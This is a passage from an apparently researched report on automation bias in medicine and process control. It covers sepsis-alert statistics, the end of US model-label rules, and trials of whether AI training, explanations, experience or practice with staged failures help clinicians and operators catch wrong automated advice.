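| Risk score | A low score for a patient whose illness shows in ways the record does not capture | Examine the patient and form a view before opening the score |
| Alert | A false alarm, or no alarm for a patient who is getting worse | Repeat the vital signs, and act on worrying ones even if there is no alert |
| Draft reply | Reassurance that overlooks something in the record, such as a new drug | Reread the patient's message beside the current medicines and recent results |
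| Note from a recorded visit | An omitted symptom, or an examination that never took place | Jot down the main complaints and findings before reading the draft, then compare |
| Record summary | An old diagnosis presented as current, or a missing allergy | Open the original entry for any fact on which the decision depends |

Omissions are the hardest of these to catch. Suppose a patient who has come about his knee mentions on his way out that his chest hurts when he climbs stairs, and the generated note covers only the knee. Proofreading the note won't reveal the omission because nothing in it looks wrong, so the doctor has to remember the remark.

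Clinicians who use a digital scribe may find it harder to check the notes it writes. According to an issue brief from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), people remember information better when they have produced it themselves, so these clinicians may recall less about their patients. The best time to check a note is therefore straight after the visit, before the next patient comes in.

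Besides automation bias and complacency, AHRQ warns that clinicians may examine an output less carefully when it confirms what they already suspect, and may stop considering rarer diagnoses once the AI has suggested a plausible one. Clinicians can partly protect themselves against both by forming a view before they see the output.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment can save lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes one of the most widely used health-record systems in the United States, released a model to predict sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

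The best-known test of the model came in 2021, when Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an external validation, a test by people other than the developer on patients the developer had not used. They examined 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients over ten months in 2018 and 2019, according to a summary from the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays (7%), and the model missed 1,709 of those (67%).

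The model also produced alerts for 18% of patients, and only 12% of those alerts were correct, according to Patient Safety Solutions, a website on preventing medical errors. Nurses therefore learned little from an alert or its absence, because a patient's chance of having sepsis was about 7% before anyone looked at the model, 12% after an alert and 5% without one.

Epic and the researchers disagreed partly over what counts as sepsis. One of the researchers said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that it defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful.

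*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) explains that another problem was the original model's use of antibiotics as a predictor. A doctor who prescribes antibiotics usually suspects an infection already. If the model raises its score in response, the higher score partly reflects her own suspicion, but she may take it as independent support.

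Epic released a revised sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using data on their own patients. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems, and it did better than the original at all of them. With the alert threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of its alerts were correct, compared with 7% to 14% for the original.

By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the revised model, but more than 100 organisations still used the original. A nurse who changes jobs may therefore move from one model to the other without knowing it.

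### What an alert means and what silence means

A nurse needs three numbers to interpret a sepsis alert: the share of sepsis cases the model catches (its *sensitivity*), the share of other patients it flags anyway (its *false-alarm rate*), and the share of all patients who develop sepsis (the *prevalence*).

Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, measured all three for the revised model in 31,951 stays at three hospitals around Boston. The model ran in the background without showing its scores to staff, so it could not influence anyone's care. Its sensitivity was 62%, its false-alarm rate 12.4% and the prevalence 3.3%. The share of alerts that were true is

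(0.62 × 0.033) / (0.62 × 0.033 + 0.124 × 0.967) ≈ 0.15,

or about one in seven. In 1,000 stays, 33 patients develop sepsis. The model gives an alert for 20 of them and misses 13, and it also gives an alert for 120 patients who don't develop sepsis.

An alert therefore raises the estimated chance that a patient has sepsis from 3.3% to about 15%. The patient probably doesn't have it, so the alert alone doesn't justify treatment, but the risk is high enough to justify going to the bedside, repeating the vital signs and looking for an infection.

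Of the 860 patients without an alert, 13 develop sepsis, so the absence of an alert lowers a patient's chance of sepsis from 3.3% to 1.5%. The model is therefore correct for 98.5% of the patients without an alert, but a model that never gave an alert would be correct for 96.7% of all patients.

Silence is even less reassuring when the nurse has her own reasons to worry. Suppose that her examination suggests a 30% chance of sepsis. If the model performs as well on such patients as on others, silence lowers that to

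(0.30 × 0.38) / (0.30 × 0.38 + 0.70 × 0.876) ≈ 0.16.

Her patient is then about as likely to have sepsis as the average patient with an alert, and she should call the doctor. The calculation is rough because the model also uses vital signs, so its errors will overlap with hers.

These figures count each stay once, but the model produces a new score every 15 minutes. Tuttle and colleagues also checked, hour by hour, whether a score above the threshold was followed by sepsis within eight hours. Sepsis followed only 4% of the time, which means 24 false alerts for each true one. If a nurse makes a five-minute bedside check after every alert, she will spend about two hours on checks for each case she finds, a workload few wards could sustain.

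Many hospitals reduce the number of alerts by muting them for a while after the first. Wong and colleagues recommend this, but when Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting for eight hours, the sepsis model's *AUC* fell from 0.62 to 0.53, barely better than the 0.5 expected from chance. The AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a patient who is about to develop sepsis than to one who is not. Tuttle and colleagues explain that an early false alert can suppress a later true one. Nurses need to know whether their hospital mutes alerts, because they can't infer anything from the absence of a new alert during those hours.

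The study also found that the model performed worse for some groups of patients. It caught only 35% of sepsis cases in patients under 34, though that group had just 54 cases. Among patients over 69, it caught 67% but gave false alarms for nearly a third of those without sepsis. A nurse can remember both facts and quickly see which patients they apply to.

### Why one hospital's figures do not fit another

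The four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied had very different results, even though all had adjusted the revised model to their own patients. The table shows what happened when each threshold was set to catch 60% of cases:

| Health system | Threshold score | Patients with sepsis | False-alarm rate | Alerts that were true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 14 | 4.1% | 17% | 13% |
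| Oregon Health & Science University | 29 | 6.4% | 12% | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 37 | 3.5% | 6% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 35 | 1.8% | 4% | 20% |

At these thresholds, a score of 30 would trigger an alert in Michigan and Oregon but not at Emory or MetroHealth. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tested the revised model at Mass General Brigham in Boston and note in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* that a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk. Someone who has never been told this will almost certainly read the score as a percentage.

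A hospital's choice of threshold affects how likely sepsis is in patients with an alert and in patients without one. At a threshold of 9, the model at Mass General Brigham caught 82% of sepsis cases, but only 11% of its alerts were correct. Fewer than 1% of patients without an alert had sepsis. Staff at a hospital that lowers its threshold should therefore expect more false alarms, but they can be slightly more confident that a patient without an alert doesn't have sepsis.

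The 60% in the table also leaves out some patients. Epic advises against relying on the revised model during a patient's first hour if there is no blood count yet, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who developed sepsis in that period. In Michigan these were 30% of sepsis cases. If none of them would have had a usable warning, the model caught about 42% of Michigan's cases (0.70 × 0.60). An emergency nurse, who sees most of her patients in their first hour, should learn this before anything else about the model.

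Other Epic models have the same problem as the sepsis model. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* covered five kinds of Epic model, including ones that predict readmission and missed appointments, and found that they performed worse and less consistently in outside tests than in Epic's own. A lesson that only repeats the developer's figures will probably make staff trust the models too much.

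### Model labels and the end of the US disclosure rule

Anyone writing a lesson about a model needs to know the model's purpose, what data it was trained on and how well it has performed. For now, US rules require developers to provide much of this information. In late 2023 the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which sets the standards for certified health records, adopted a transparency requirement for predictive AI in those records. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) calls it the first federal requirement of its kind.

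The HTI-1 rule requires developers to give users 31 "source attributes", including who built and paid for the tool, its intended use, its known risks, its training data and how it was tested. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) says the list also covers uses for which the tool is unsuitable, and that users must be able to reach a plain-language description on the screen or through a link. Such a summary is called a *model card* or "model facts" label, and the California Attorney General (2026) compared it to a nutrition label.

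ONC's *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) urged clinicians to tell their managers and software developers to "show me the source attributes!" Less than two years later, ONC decided to abolish the requirement to disclose those attributes. Its new rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), presents the changes as a way to reduce the burden on developers. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), the requirement ends on December 28, 2026, along with developers' duty to apply risk management to decision-support tools. Pennic's *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (2026) reports that the government expects the whole rule to save $1.55 billion.

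One of ONC's reasons was that clinicians rarely opened the model cards while caring for patients. It also argued that algorithm safety was a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and a federal rule against discrimination. According to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*, the original proposal had cited a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness.

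Most commenters on the proposal opposed removing the labels. Some argued that the labels were really for the hospital staff who buy AI tools and oversee their safety. Nonalgorithmic adds that many decision-support tools in health records fall outside the FDA's review.

ONC is probably right that a label with 31 entries is a poor way to teach a nurse on a night shift. Someone should therefore turn it into a better lesson, which is much harder to do without the label. Still, the label was never enough by itself, because a developer cannot know how many alerts will be true on a particular ward, so hospitals have to measure that themselves.

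After December 28, hospitals can still demand the same information in their contracts, and Nonalgorithmic recommends that they ask for it again with every update. A large hospital chain may well get it, but a small rural hospital has less bargaining power and probably fewer staff who could test the model themselves.

### What clinicians know and what they want to learn

Even senior clinicians may have had no training in machine learning. *Perceptions and knowledge of machine learning for paediatric related decision support* (Leonard, Lyttle and colleagues, 2026) surveyed lead clinicians at 65 emergency departments that treat children in the UK and Ireland in the summer of 2024. Only three had any training in the subject, and only one of those had taken an accredited course. But 89% wanted to learn more, and about 70% wanted machine learning to be part of medical training.

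The survey included a general lesson, a three-and-a-half-minute video on types of decision support and basic AI concepts. The share of clinicians who said they understood deep learning rose from 32% to 57%, and the share who said they understood AI rose from 80% to 89%. These are only self-ratings, made just after the video. Only 11% of the clinicians reported using machine-learning tools, so most had no particular tool to learn about.

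Doctors about to receive a particular tool ask for more specific things. *Barriers and Opportunities Regarding Implementation of a Machine Learning-Based Acute Heart Failure* (Sax, Sturmer and colleagues, 2022) studied emergency physicians at Kaiser Permanente in California before they received a model that predicts the risk of serious harm in patients with heart failure. Of the 67 who answered a survey in 2021, only 8% said they would be uncomfortable using such a model after learning how it worked. In interviews with eight physicians, some asked for a session on the tool before it arrived, and one wanted to know which patients to use it for. They also wanted to hear what happened to their patients afterwards, and one asked for feedback whenever the model changed.

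Dutch general practices received training of this kind before a four-month trial in 2018 of a tool made by the company Pacmed. The tool showed the expected results of different treatments for a urinary tract infection, based on similar patients in a database. *Usability and Usefulness of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Decision Support Software* (Herter, Khuc and colleagues, 2026) reports that the training sessions explained the software and how to use it responsibly. Of the 67 doctors and assistants who answered a survey afterwards, 67% trusted the tool's output and 73% said they could understand how the algorithm reached its predictions.

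However, 66% were unsure whether the tool had improved their patients' outcomes, although a companion study linked it to more successful treatment. Users had little chance to find out for themselves because they completed only about eight analyses each on average, while players in the assembly-line game needed dozens of rounds to learn Marvin's errors. Staff who use a tool so rarely will not discover its weaknesses through experience, so they need to be taught what those weaknesses are.

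A general course can teach clinicians why most alerts for a rare condition are false, but a nurse needs a lesson on her own hospital's model to learn that it is unreliable in the first hour, or that it sends no further alerts for eight hours after the first one. If a hospital has 20 tools and spends half an hour on each, though, every new employee needs ten hours of training, and much of it will soon be out of date.

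A sensible compromise would be to teach the general ideas once, in medical or nursing school, and give staff a single page on each tool they use. For the sepsis model, the page would list the version, the alert threshold, the share of alerts that are correct at that hospital, the kinds of patients the model tends to miss and what to do after an alert. Staff could practice on a few cases, including one where a patient has sepsis but the model gives no alert. The hospital could reissue the page whenever the version or threshold changed. A monthly count of true, false and missing alerts on each ward would give clinicians some of the feedback that the Kaiser physicians wanted.

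## Does AI training help clinicians catch wrong advice?

No study has yet shown that AI training helps clinicians catch wrong advice. In one trial, physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on AI still made much worse diagnoses when a chatbot gave them wrong suggestions, but the trial included no untrained physicians for comparison. No trial seems to have randomly assigned clinicians to take or skip a full course and then counted the errors they caught. There is better evidence that clinical experience partly protects clinicians against wrong advice.

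### A trial of trained physicians in Pakistan

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues describe a trial they ran with 44 physicians in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write instructions for them and how to evaluate their output critically. They then had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes, short written descriptions of imaginary patients. They could use conventional reference sources and, if they wanted, consult suggestions from ChatGPT (running GPT-4o).

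The researchers randomly divided the physicians into two groups of 22. One group could see ChatGPT's unmodified suggestions. The other could see suggestions in which the researchers had planted clinically significant errors for three of the six cases. According to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), physicians had to name three likely diagnoses, give the evidence for and against them, pick the most likely one and propose next steps. Three other physicians marked the answers without knowing which group each came from.

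Physicians given unmodified suggestions scored 84.9% on average, while those given suggestions that included planted errors scored 73.3%. The statistically adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7 in the preprint). The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second.

These averages include three cases in which neither group received planted errors. If the errors did not affect scores in those cases, they lowered scores by about 28 points in each of the other three. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, which summarises research for doctors. The suggestions could not have misled physicians who never looked at them, so the errors probably lowered scores by more among those who did.

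The trial shows that physicians can still be vulnerable to wrong advice after a fairly long course that includes lessons on judging AI output. It can't show whether the course helped, because both groups had taken it. Untrained physicians might have lost 25 points, in which case the training prevented almost half of the harm. They might also have lost the same 14 points, or fewer if the course made people overconfident, as Rismani and colleagues suspected of their longer video about a writing assistant.

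It is also unclear how large the effect would be on a ward, where errors would probably be rarer and a physician can go back and ask the patient another question, which isn't possible with a vignette.

### Is the problem AI, or wrong information in general?

In a reply to the trial, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu argued that wrong information from any source has a similar effect. The trial cannot rule this out. To test it, researchers could give a third group the same wrong suggestions but attribute them to a colleague or a textbook. If doctors follow plausible advice whatever its source, courses may need to give them more practice in checking suggestions against the patient's symptoms and test results, and lessons on how language models work may add little.

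Zwaan and colleagues also argued that uniform scepticism is the wrong response, and an earlier trial in Pakistan shows how much it could harm diagnosis. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, researchers randomly assigned 60 AI-trained physicians to use conventional resources with or without a language model. The 58 who finished scored 71.4% with the model and 42.6% without it, an adjusted difference of 27.5 points. The model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it, so they were already failing to benefit from some of its good advice. A course that made them distrust all of it would have made their diagnoses worse.

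The physicians' large gain cannot be confidently credited to the training, because the trial randomised access to the model, not training. An American trial that also randomised access, but had no such course, found almost no gain. In that trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), 50 physicians took part. Those with access to a language model scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. But the Americans had much less room to improve, since they scored 74% without AI, compared with only 42.6% for the Pakistani physicians.

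Showing clinicians an AI's errors during training can also make them trust it too little. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, found over-reliance or similar biases in ten of them. But it also describes studies in which trust collapsed after people saw the AI make mistakes, even though the AI was performing as well as expected.

### How few trials test training

The closest researchers have come to randomising instruction is showing people a sentence or two on a screen. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, gave 186 fourth-year medical students three cases, each with two plausible diagnoses. After the students chose one diagnosis, they read an argument for the other, attributed to ChatGPT. Half the students also saw a prominent warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes and that they should check important information.

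The students changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time with the warning and 15.3% without it. The estimate is too imprecise to rule out that the warning halved or doubled the odds of a change. The warning also had little unthinking trust to correct, since the students gave the advice about half the weight that people gave to advice in earlier experiments. Because the cases were ambiguous, the result shows how readily students took advice, but not whether they could recognise when it was wrong.

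Sakamoto, Harada and Shimizu (2024), in *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, tried a more specific instruction. They asked 20 physicians in Japan to diagnose 20 written cases, with three minutes per case. Each case came with an AI-generated list of ten possible diagnoses, and half of the lists did not contain the right one. Ten of the physicians, chosen at random, also had to say whether they thought the right diagnosis was on the list.

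Asking physicians whether the AI's list contained the correct diagnosis did not help them. Those who were asked diagnosed 41.5% of cases correctly, compared with 46% for those who weren't. The study was small, but its confidence interval suggests that any benefit was less than 4 percentage points. The physicians' answers suggest that they often lacked the knowledge to judge the list. They said it contained the diagnosis in 87% of the cases where it did, but also in 64% of the cases where it didn't.

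Medical schools have tried longer lessons, but without comparison groups. Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, gave 185 second-year students a lecture on AI's capabilities and limitations. The students then ranked possible diagnoses for a case before and after using a chatbot. The chatbot made 65 students more accurate and 26 less accurate. Both groups reported being influenced by the AI more than students whose accuracy did not change did, so they seem to have noticed its influence without knowing whether it was good. Because no group skipped the lecture, there is no way to tell whether more students would have become less accurate without it.

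An older experiment gives reason to doubt that general knowledge of AI is enough. In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) asked 220 American clinicians, mostly psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for imaginary patients. The clinicians saw simulated machine-learning recommendations for most of the patients, and a third of the recommendations were wrong. Those who described themselves as "extremely familiar" with machine learning chose the recommended drug 5% of the time, compared with 34% for those who were "not at all familiar".

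But the clinicians who knew more about machine learning also tended to choose worse treatments and to be more confident in them. Both correlations were weak (−0.19 with accuracy and 0.13 with confidence). The clinicians also rated their own familiarity, and 44% claimed to be very or extremely familiar with machine learning, which is surprisingly high for 2019. Still, the correlations are what one would expect if knowing about AI made people reject advice without helping them judge it.

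*Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* (Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues, 2025) tested a program that grades biopsies of the larynx and labels each prediction as high or low confidence. Eight French pathologists each examined 115 slides twice, with and without the program, at least two weeks apart. They all had a tutorial by video call and a written guide.

The program helped overall. In 312 examinations of slides with invasive cancer, pathologists missed the cancer about 54 times without AI and 35 times with it. In 19 of those 35 misses, the program was wrong too. In five of those 19, the same pathologist had recognised the cancer when working alone, so the program probably misled them. In most of the remaining misses, the program correctly predicted cancer but the pathologist chose a less serious diagnosis.

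The 19 shared misses came from only six slides. All six had low confidence scores and showed either visible problems, such as crushed tissue or slanting cuts, or an unusual cancer growing beneath a normal surface. A tutorial could cover such slides in a few minutes by showing pathologists examples and telling them to ignore a negative result from the program on slides like these. But everyone in the study had the same tutorial, so the study can't show how much any instruction helps.

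Most research on nurses, who receive many of the alerts in hospitals, addresses the question even less directly. According to *NAVIGATE‐AI Nursing Framework*, 94.3% of the nurses in one Iranian study had no AI training. *Artificial intelligence in nursing*, a systematic review, covers nurses' attitudes, AI literacy and willingness to use AI. In one Saudi survey it describes, people who scored higher on an AI knowledge test also had more positive attitudes to AI. That result doesn't show whether they would notice a false alarm or a missing one.

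Radiology researchers have varied the AI's advice, its explanations and the seniority of the people reading the images, but apparently not their training in AI. A radiologist quoted in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* recommends structured lessons on common failure modes and teaching based on cases where the human and the AI disagreed. The proposal is sensible but still needs a trial. Trials have randomised on-screen nudges, as in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, or the way doctors and AI work together, but these change the system rather than clinicians' training.

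A trial of training would need about 240 physicians to have an 80% chance of detecting a course that cut the harm from wrong advice from 14 points to 7, if scores varied as much as they did in Qazi and colleagues' trial. Half of the physicians would take the course before the test and half after it, and half of each group would receive advice with planted errors. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) proposes a smaller trial with about 150 medical students, in which the training would consist of planted errors in one or two unscored questions, with a little feedback.

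### Can explanations do the work of training?

In experiments, explanations shown beside an AI's outputs have often failed to protect people from wrong advice, and have sometimes made it more persuasive. Explanations may therefore not replace training, even though they might help a doctor notice when a model suggests pneumonia for a bad reason.

In the best-known test, published in JAMA in December 2023, Jabbour and colleagues asked clinicians in 13 US states to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was causing imaginary patients' breathing failure. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, the clinicians were right 73% of the time without AI. Predictions from a standard model raised this to 75.9%, or 77.4% with image-based explanations.

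The researchers also showed the clinicians predictions from a model they had deliberately biased. Accuracy fell to 61.7%, or to 63.9% when the predictions came with explanations. The 2.2-point difference was not statistically significant, and even if real, it made up for only about a fifth of the lost accuracy. Two-thirds of the participants had not known that AI could be systematically biased against some groups of patients. They may therefore not have known what to look for in the explanations, so explanations might still help people who have learned to read them.

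Jacobs and colleagues found that one kind of explanation may even do harm. The clinicians' average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.357 without a recommendation and 0.298 with a wrong one. It was 0.262 when the wrong recommendation came with a list of four features of the patient's history that had supposedly influenced it. This was the only kind of explanation that gave a significantly lower score than no recommendation, but the differences between the kinds of explanation were not significant.

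Written explanations can be especially persuasive to beginners. In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) randomly divided 111 medical students who had not yet begun their main hospital placements into three groups of 37. All the students answered 25 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. One group received correct AI-generated explanations, another received misleading ones and the third received none. The misleading explanations often started from accurate facts and drew a false conclusion.

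According to a news report by Solan (2026), the students with no explanations got 21% of the questions right, those with correct explanations got 23%, and those with misleading explanations got 9%. Both kinds of explanation raised average confidence by about half a point on a three-point scale. Students with misleading explanations were about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones, so they could no longer use their own doubt to decide when to check an answer.

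The experiment shows how easily a plausible argument can mislead someone who can't judge it, but its figures should be treated with caution. If each question had five options, the students without explanations did no better than chance. Among students given misleading explanations, 70% of wrong answers matched the one the explanation supported, so these students followed the explanations about 64% of the time. Students given correct explanations chose the right answer only 23% of the time. It is hard to see why students would follow false explanations so much more often, unless the correct ones pointed less clearly to an answer.

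*Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* (Ong, Sui and colleagues, 2026) compared this result with a more optimistic one from *AI literacy mediates AI assisted diagnosis participation and critical thinking* (Yang, Deng and colleagues, 2026). The latter study followed 372 medical students through a year of hospital placements, where they used diagnostic AI under the supervision of senior doctors. Students who used it more at the start tended to report better AI literacy after six months. Those with better AI literacy at that point tended to report better critical thinking after a year.

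Ong and colleagues suggest that the students in the second study benefited from supervision and from actively working through real cases. This is plausible because a supervisor can tell a student whether the AI or the student was wrong. But the two studies also measured different things. Teng and colleagues marked answers, while Yang and colleagues asked students to rate themselves, and people are poor judges of their own reliance on AI. The second study had no group without AI, and keen students may have both used the tools more and improved faster. Its figures are also inconsistent. It reports that AI literacy accounted for 38% of the link between AI use and critical thinking, but the effects it lists (0.142 out of 0.237) give 60%.

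Explanations can still help overall when the AI is usually right. Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, studied 3,855 diagnostic decisions by 257 medical students. Explanations raised accuracy by 6.3 percentage points when the AI was correct, which was 73% of the time, and lowered it when the AI was wrong. With that mix of cases, explanations would lower overall accuracy only if they lowered accuracy by more than 17 points in the cases where the AI was wrong.

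Results are mixed on whether AI explanations help qualified doctors. In a study published in Nature Medicine in August 2026, clinicians performed best when they saw only the model's prediction, according to HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis*. But in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, an experiment with 101 radiologists, those who saw the model's reasoning step by step were 7.2% more accurate than those who saw only its diagnosis, and 9.7% more accurate than those who saw a list of five possible diagnoses (Spitzer, 2026).

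The 7.2% advantage is barely statistically significant (P = 0.040), and would not be after a standard correction for multiple comparisons. If it is real, it is probably because radiologists can check each step against the images and their own knowledge, whereas the students in Teng and colleagues' experiment lacked the knowledge to check the explanations.

### Does experience protect clinicians?

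Clinical experience usually reduces the harm from wrong advice but does not prevent it. The clearest evidence comes from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists in three experience groups assessed 50 mammograms. They used BI-RADS, which RSNA, the Radiological Society of North America, describes as a standard system for categorising breast-imaging findings. They believed that a new AI product was suggesting a category for each one, but the researchers had made up the suggestions. The first ten were all correct. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, gives the results:

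| Radiologist's experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did about equally well when the AI's suggestions were right, so a hospital that looked only at those cases would miss the benefit of experience. When the AI was wrong, even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time. The ten correct suggestions at the start may have made them expect the later ones to be correct too, much as half an hour of faultless driving made the drivers on Volvo's test track expect it to continue.

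Results from other specialties are mixed. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* compared 20 junior and senior residents (doctors in specialist training) on imaginary breast-imaging cases. The seniors' odds of automation bias were about one-eleventh of the juniors', a large effect for such a small sample. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* studied doctors looking for signs of disease in the oesophagus. Wrong AI advice led them to change their decision incorrectly 16.4% of the time, with no significant difference between experts and others. In the French pathology study, which had only eight pathologists, specialists who followed the program's advice tended to make less serious mistakes than their less experienced colleagues.

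Experience probably helps because it gives doctors an opinion to compare with the AI's. Xu, a researcher on the Nature Medicine study, explained in MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI against their training. A non-expert may instead use the AI's explanation to form an opinion. But Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that physicians also became more likely to defer to the AI when they saw its suggestion before making their own assessment.

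Medical knowledge may therefore matter more in training than lessons on AI. Waldock, Lam and colleagues (2025), in *Which curriculum components do medical students find most helpful*, asked 148 final-year students in London to judge ten exam answers from GPT-3.5, five of which were wrong. Most of the students' comments about what had helped in their official courses mentioned pathology or interactive sessions on cases. Hardly any students knew about writing instructions for language models, which the course in Pakistan covered.

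These students weren't too trusting, either. On average, 71% recognised a wrong answer as wrong, but only 57% recognised a right answer as right. Telling them to be more careful would probably have led them to reject even more right answers. They needed to know more about the diseases in the questions, at least on the topics where they were guessing.

A short AI course could teach junior staff which outputs to take to a senior colleague, though it can't replace years of clinical practice. In the pathology study, for example, a newly qualified pathologist could have asked for a second opinion on every slide with both a low confidence score and damaged tissue. Hospitals will also have to give juniors enough practice without AI to become experienced. Ong and colleagues warn of "never-skilling", in which new doctors fail to develop abilities that their seniors acquired before AI arrived. Bainbridge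 reported a similar worry about plant operators.

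## Does practising with failures make control-room operators more careful?

Practising with an automated aid's failures makes people check it more thoroughly, but mainly for the kind of failure they have practised. In one experiment, students who had seen an aid miss faults during training were much better at catching the next missed fault, yet about three-quarters of them still followed the aid when it gave a wrong diagnosis. Nearly all the evidence comes from engineering students in simulated control rooms. Researchers have studied licensed crews, but on other questions, so it is uncertain how much crews would gain from the same training.

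### How the Berlin experiments measured checking

Psychologists at the Berlin Institute of Technology ran the main series of experiments. Participants supervised a simulated life-support system for a spacecraft, which stood in for an industrial plant. Automatic subsystems held oxygen, pressure, temperature and other values within target ranges, but occasionally a valve leaked or jammed, or a sensor failed. An aid called AFIRA was supposed to raise an alarm, name the fault and propose a repair. Participants also had to log a reading every minute and click on an icon that appeared at random, so they could not give AFIRA their full attention.

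The simulation hid its readings, which let the researchers measure directly how much participants checked. Participants had to click on a tank level, a flow rate or a graph of the last few minutes to see it, and it disappeared after ten seconds. The researchers worked out in advance which readings a person needed to confirm each diagnosis, then counted how many of these the participant had opened before ordering a repair. Someone who opened two of the four necessary readings scored 50%, and a low score was a sign of complacency.

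### Wrong diagnoses and missed faults

The first experiment had 24 participants. All were told that AFIRA might fail, and some also saw it give wrong diagnoses during training. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, reports that this second group checked AFIRA's later diagnoses more thoroughly. But they did not look at the readings more often when AFIRA reported no fault, so they were probably no better prepared for a fault that it missed.

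In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012), 21% of the participants followed a wrong diagnosis that AFIRA gave during the test. They had generally been checking less than the others. Only about five people made this error, too few to show whether practice had reduced errors as well as increasing checking.

Bahner and colleagues then tried practice with missed faults. They told 24 engineering students that AFIRA could fail and that they should cross-check it. For half of the students, AFIRA also missed two of the ten faults in training, and the experimenter gave feedback to make sure they noticed. The test lasted 100 minutes and included 14 faults. AFIRA missed the tenth and thirteenth and misdiagnosed the last. The researchers excluded one student who had not followed instructions. The results for the other 23 were:

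| | Practised with missed faults | Only warned |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute while AFIRA was silent | 19.1 | 14.4 |
| Overlooked the first missed fault | 18% | 80% |
| Overlooked the second missed fault | 18% | 22% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | about 74% | about 74% |

Compared with students who had only heard the warning, those who had practised with missed faults opened about a third more readings while everything seemed normal, and far fewer of them overlooked the first fault that AFIRA missed. On the second missed fault, the warning-only group did almost as well. Most of them had just overlooked the first, which seems to have taught them what the warning did not. The best argument for staging failures in training is that a simulator is a much safer place to learn this than a refinery.

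Practice with missed faults did not make students check diagnoses more carefully. Both groups opened about 60% of the readings they needed to confirm a diagnosis. Students who caught the wrong diagnosis had already been more careful during earlier faults, opening 89% of the necessary readings, compared with 49% for those who followed it.

Bahner and colleagues think people should treat the two functions separately, because an operator who has learned that an alarm is unreliable has no reason to reject good diagnoses. This is what Lee and See meant by specific trust. But teaching it takes more work, because trainers have to stage a failure of every function. For AFIRA, that means at least a missed fault and a wrong diagnosis. An AI system that also summarises logs and answers questions would need more exercises, and trainers cannot stage failures that nobody has thought of.

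### Does one failure have a lasting effect?

A single failure can make people check more carefully for at least a couple of hours. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation*, studied 88 engineering students who had all passed a test on finding and repairing faults by hand. The researchers warned everyone that AFIRA was not perfect and told them to check every diagnosis. For half of the students, AFIRA's first diagnosis of the session was wrong. It then gave either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses before a final wrong one. The table shows how many students followed that last diagnosis:

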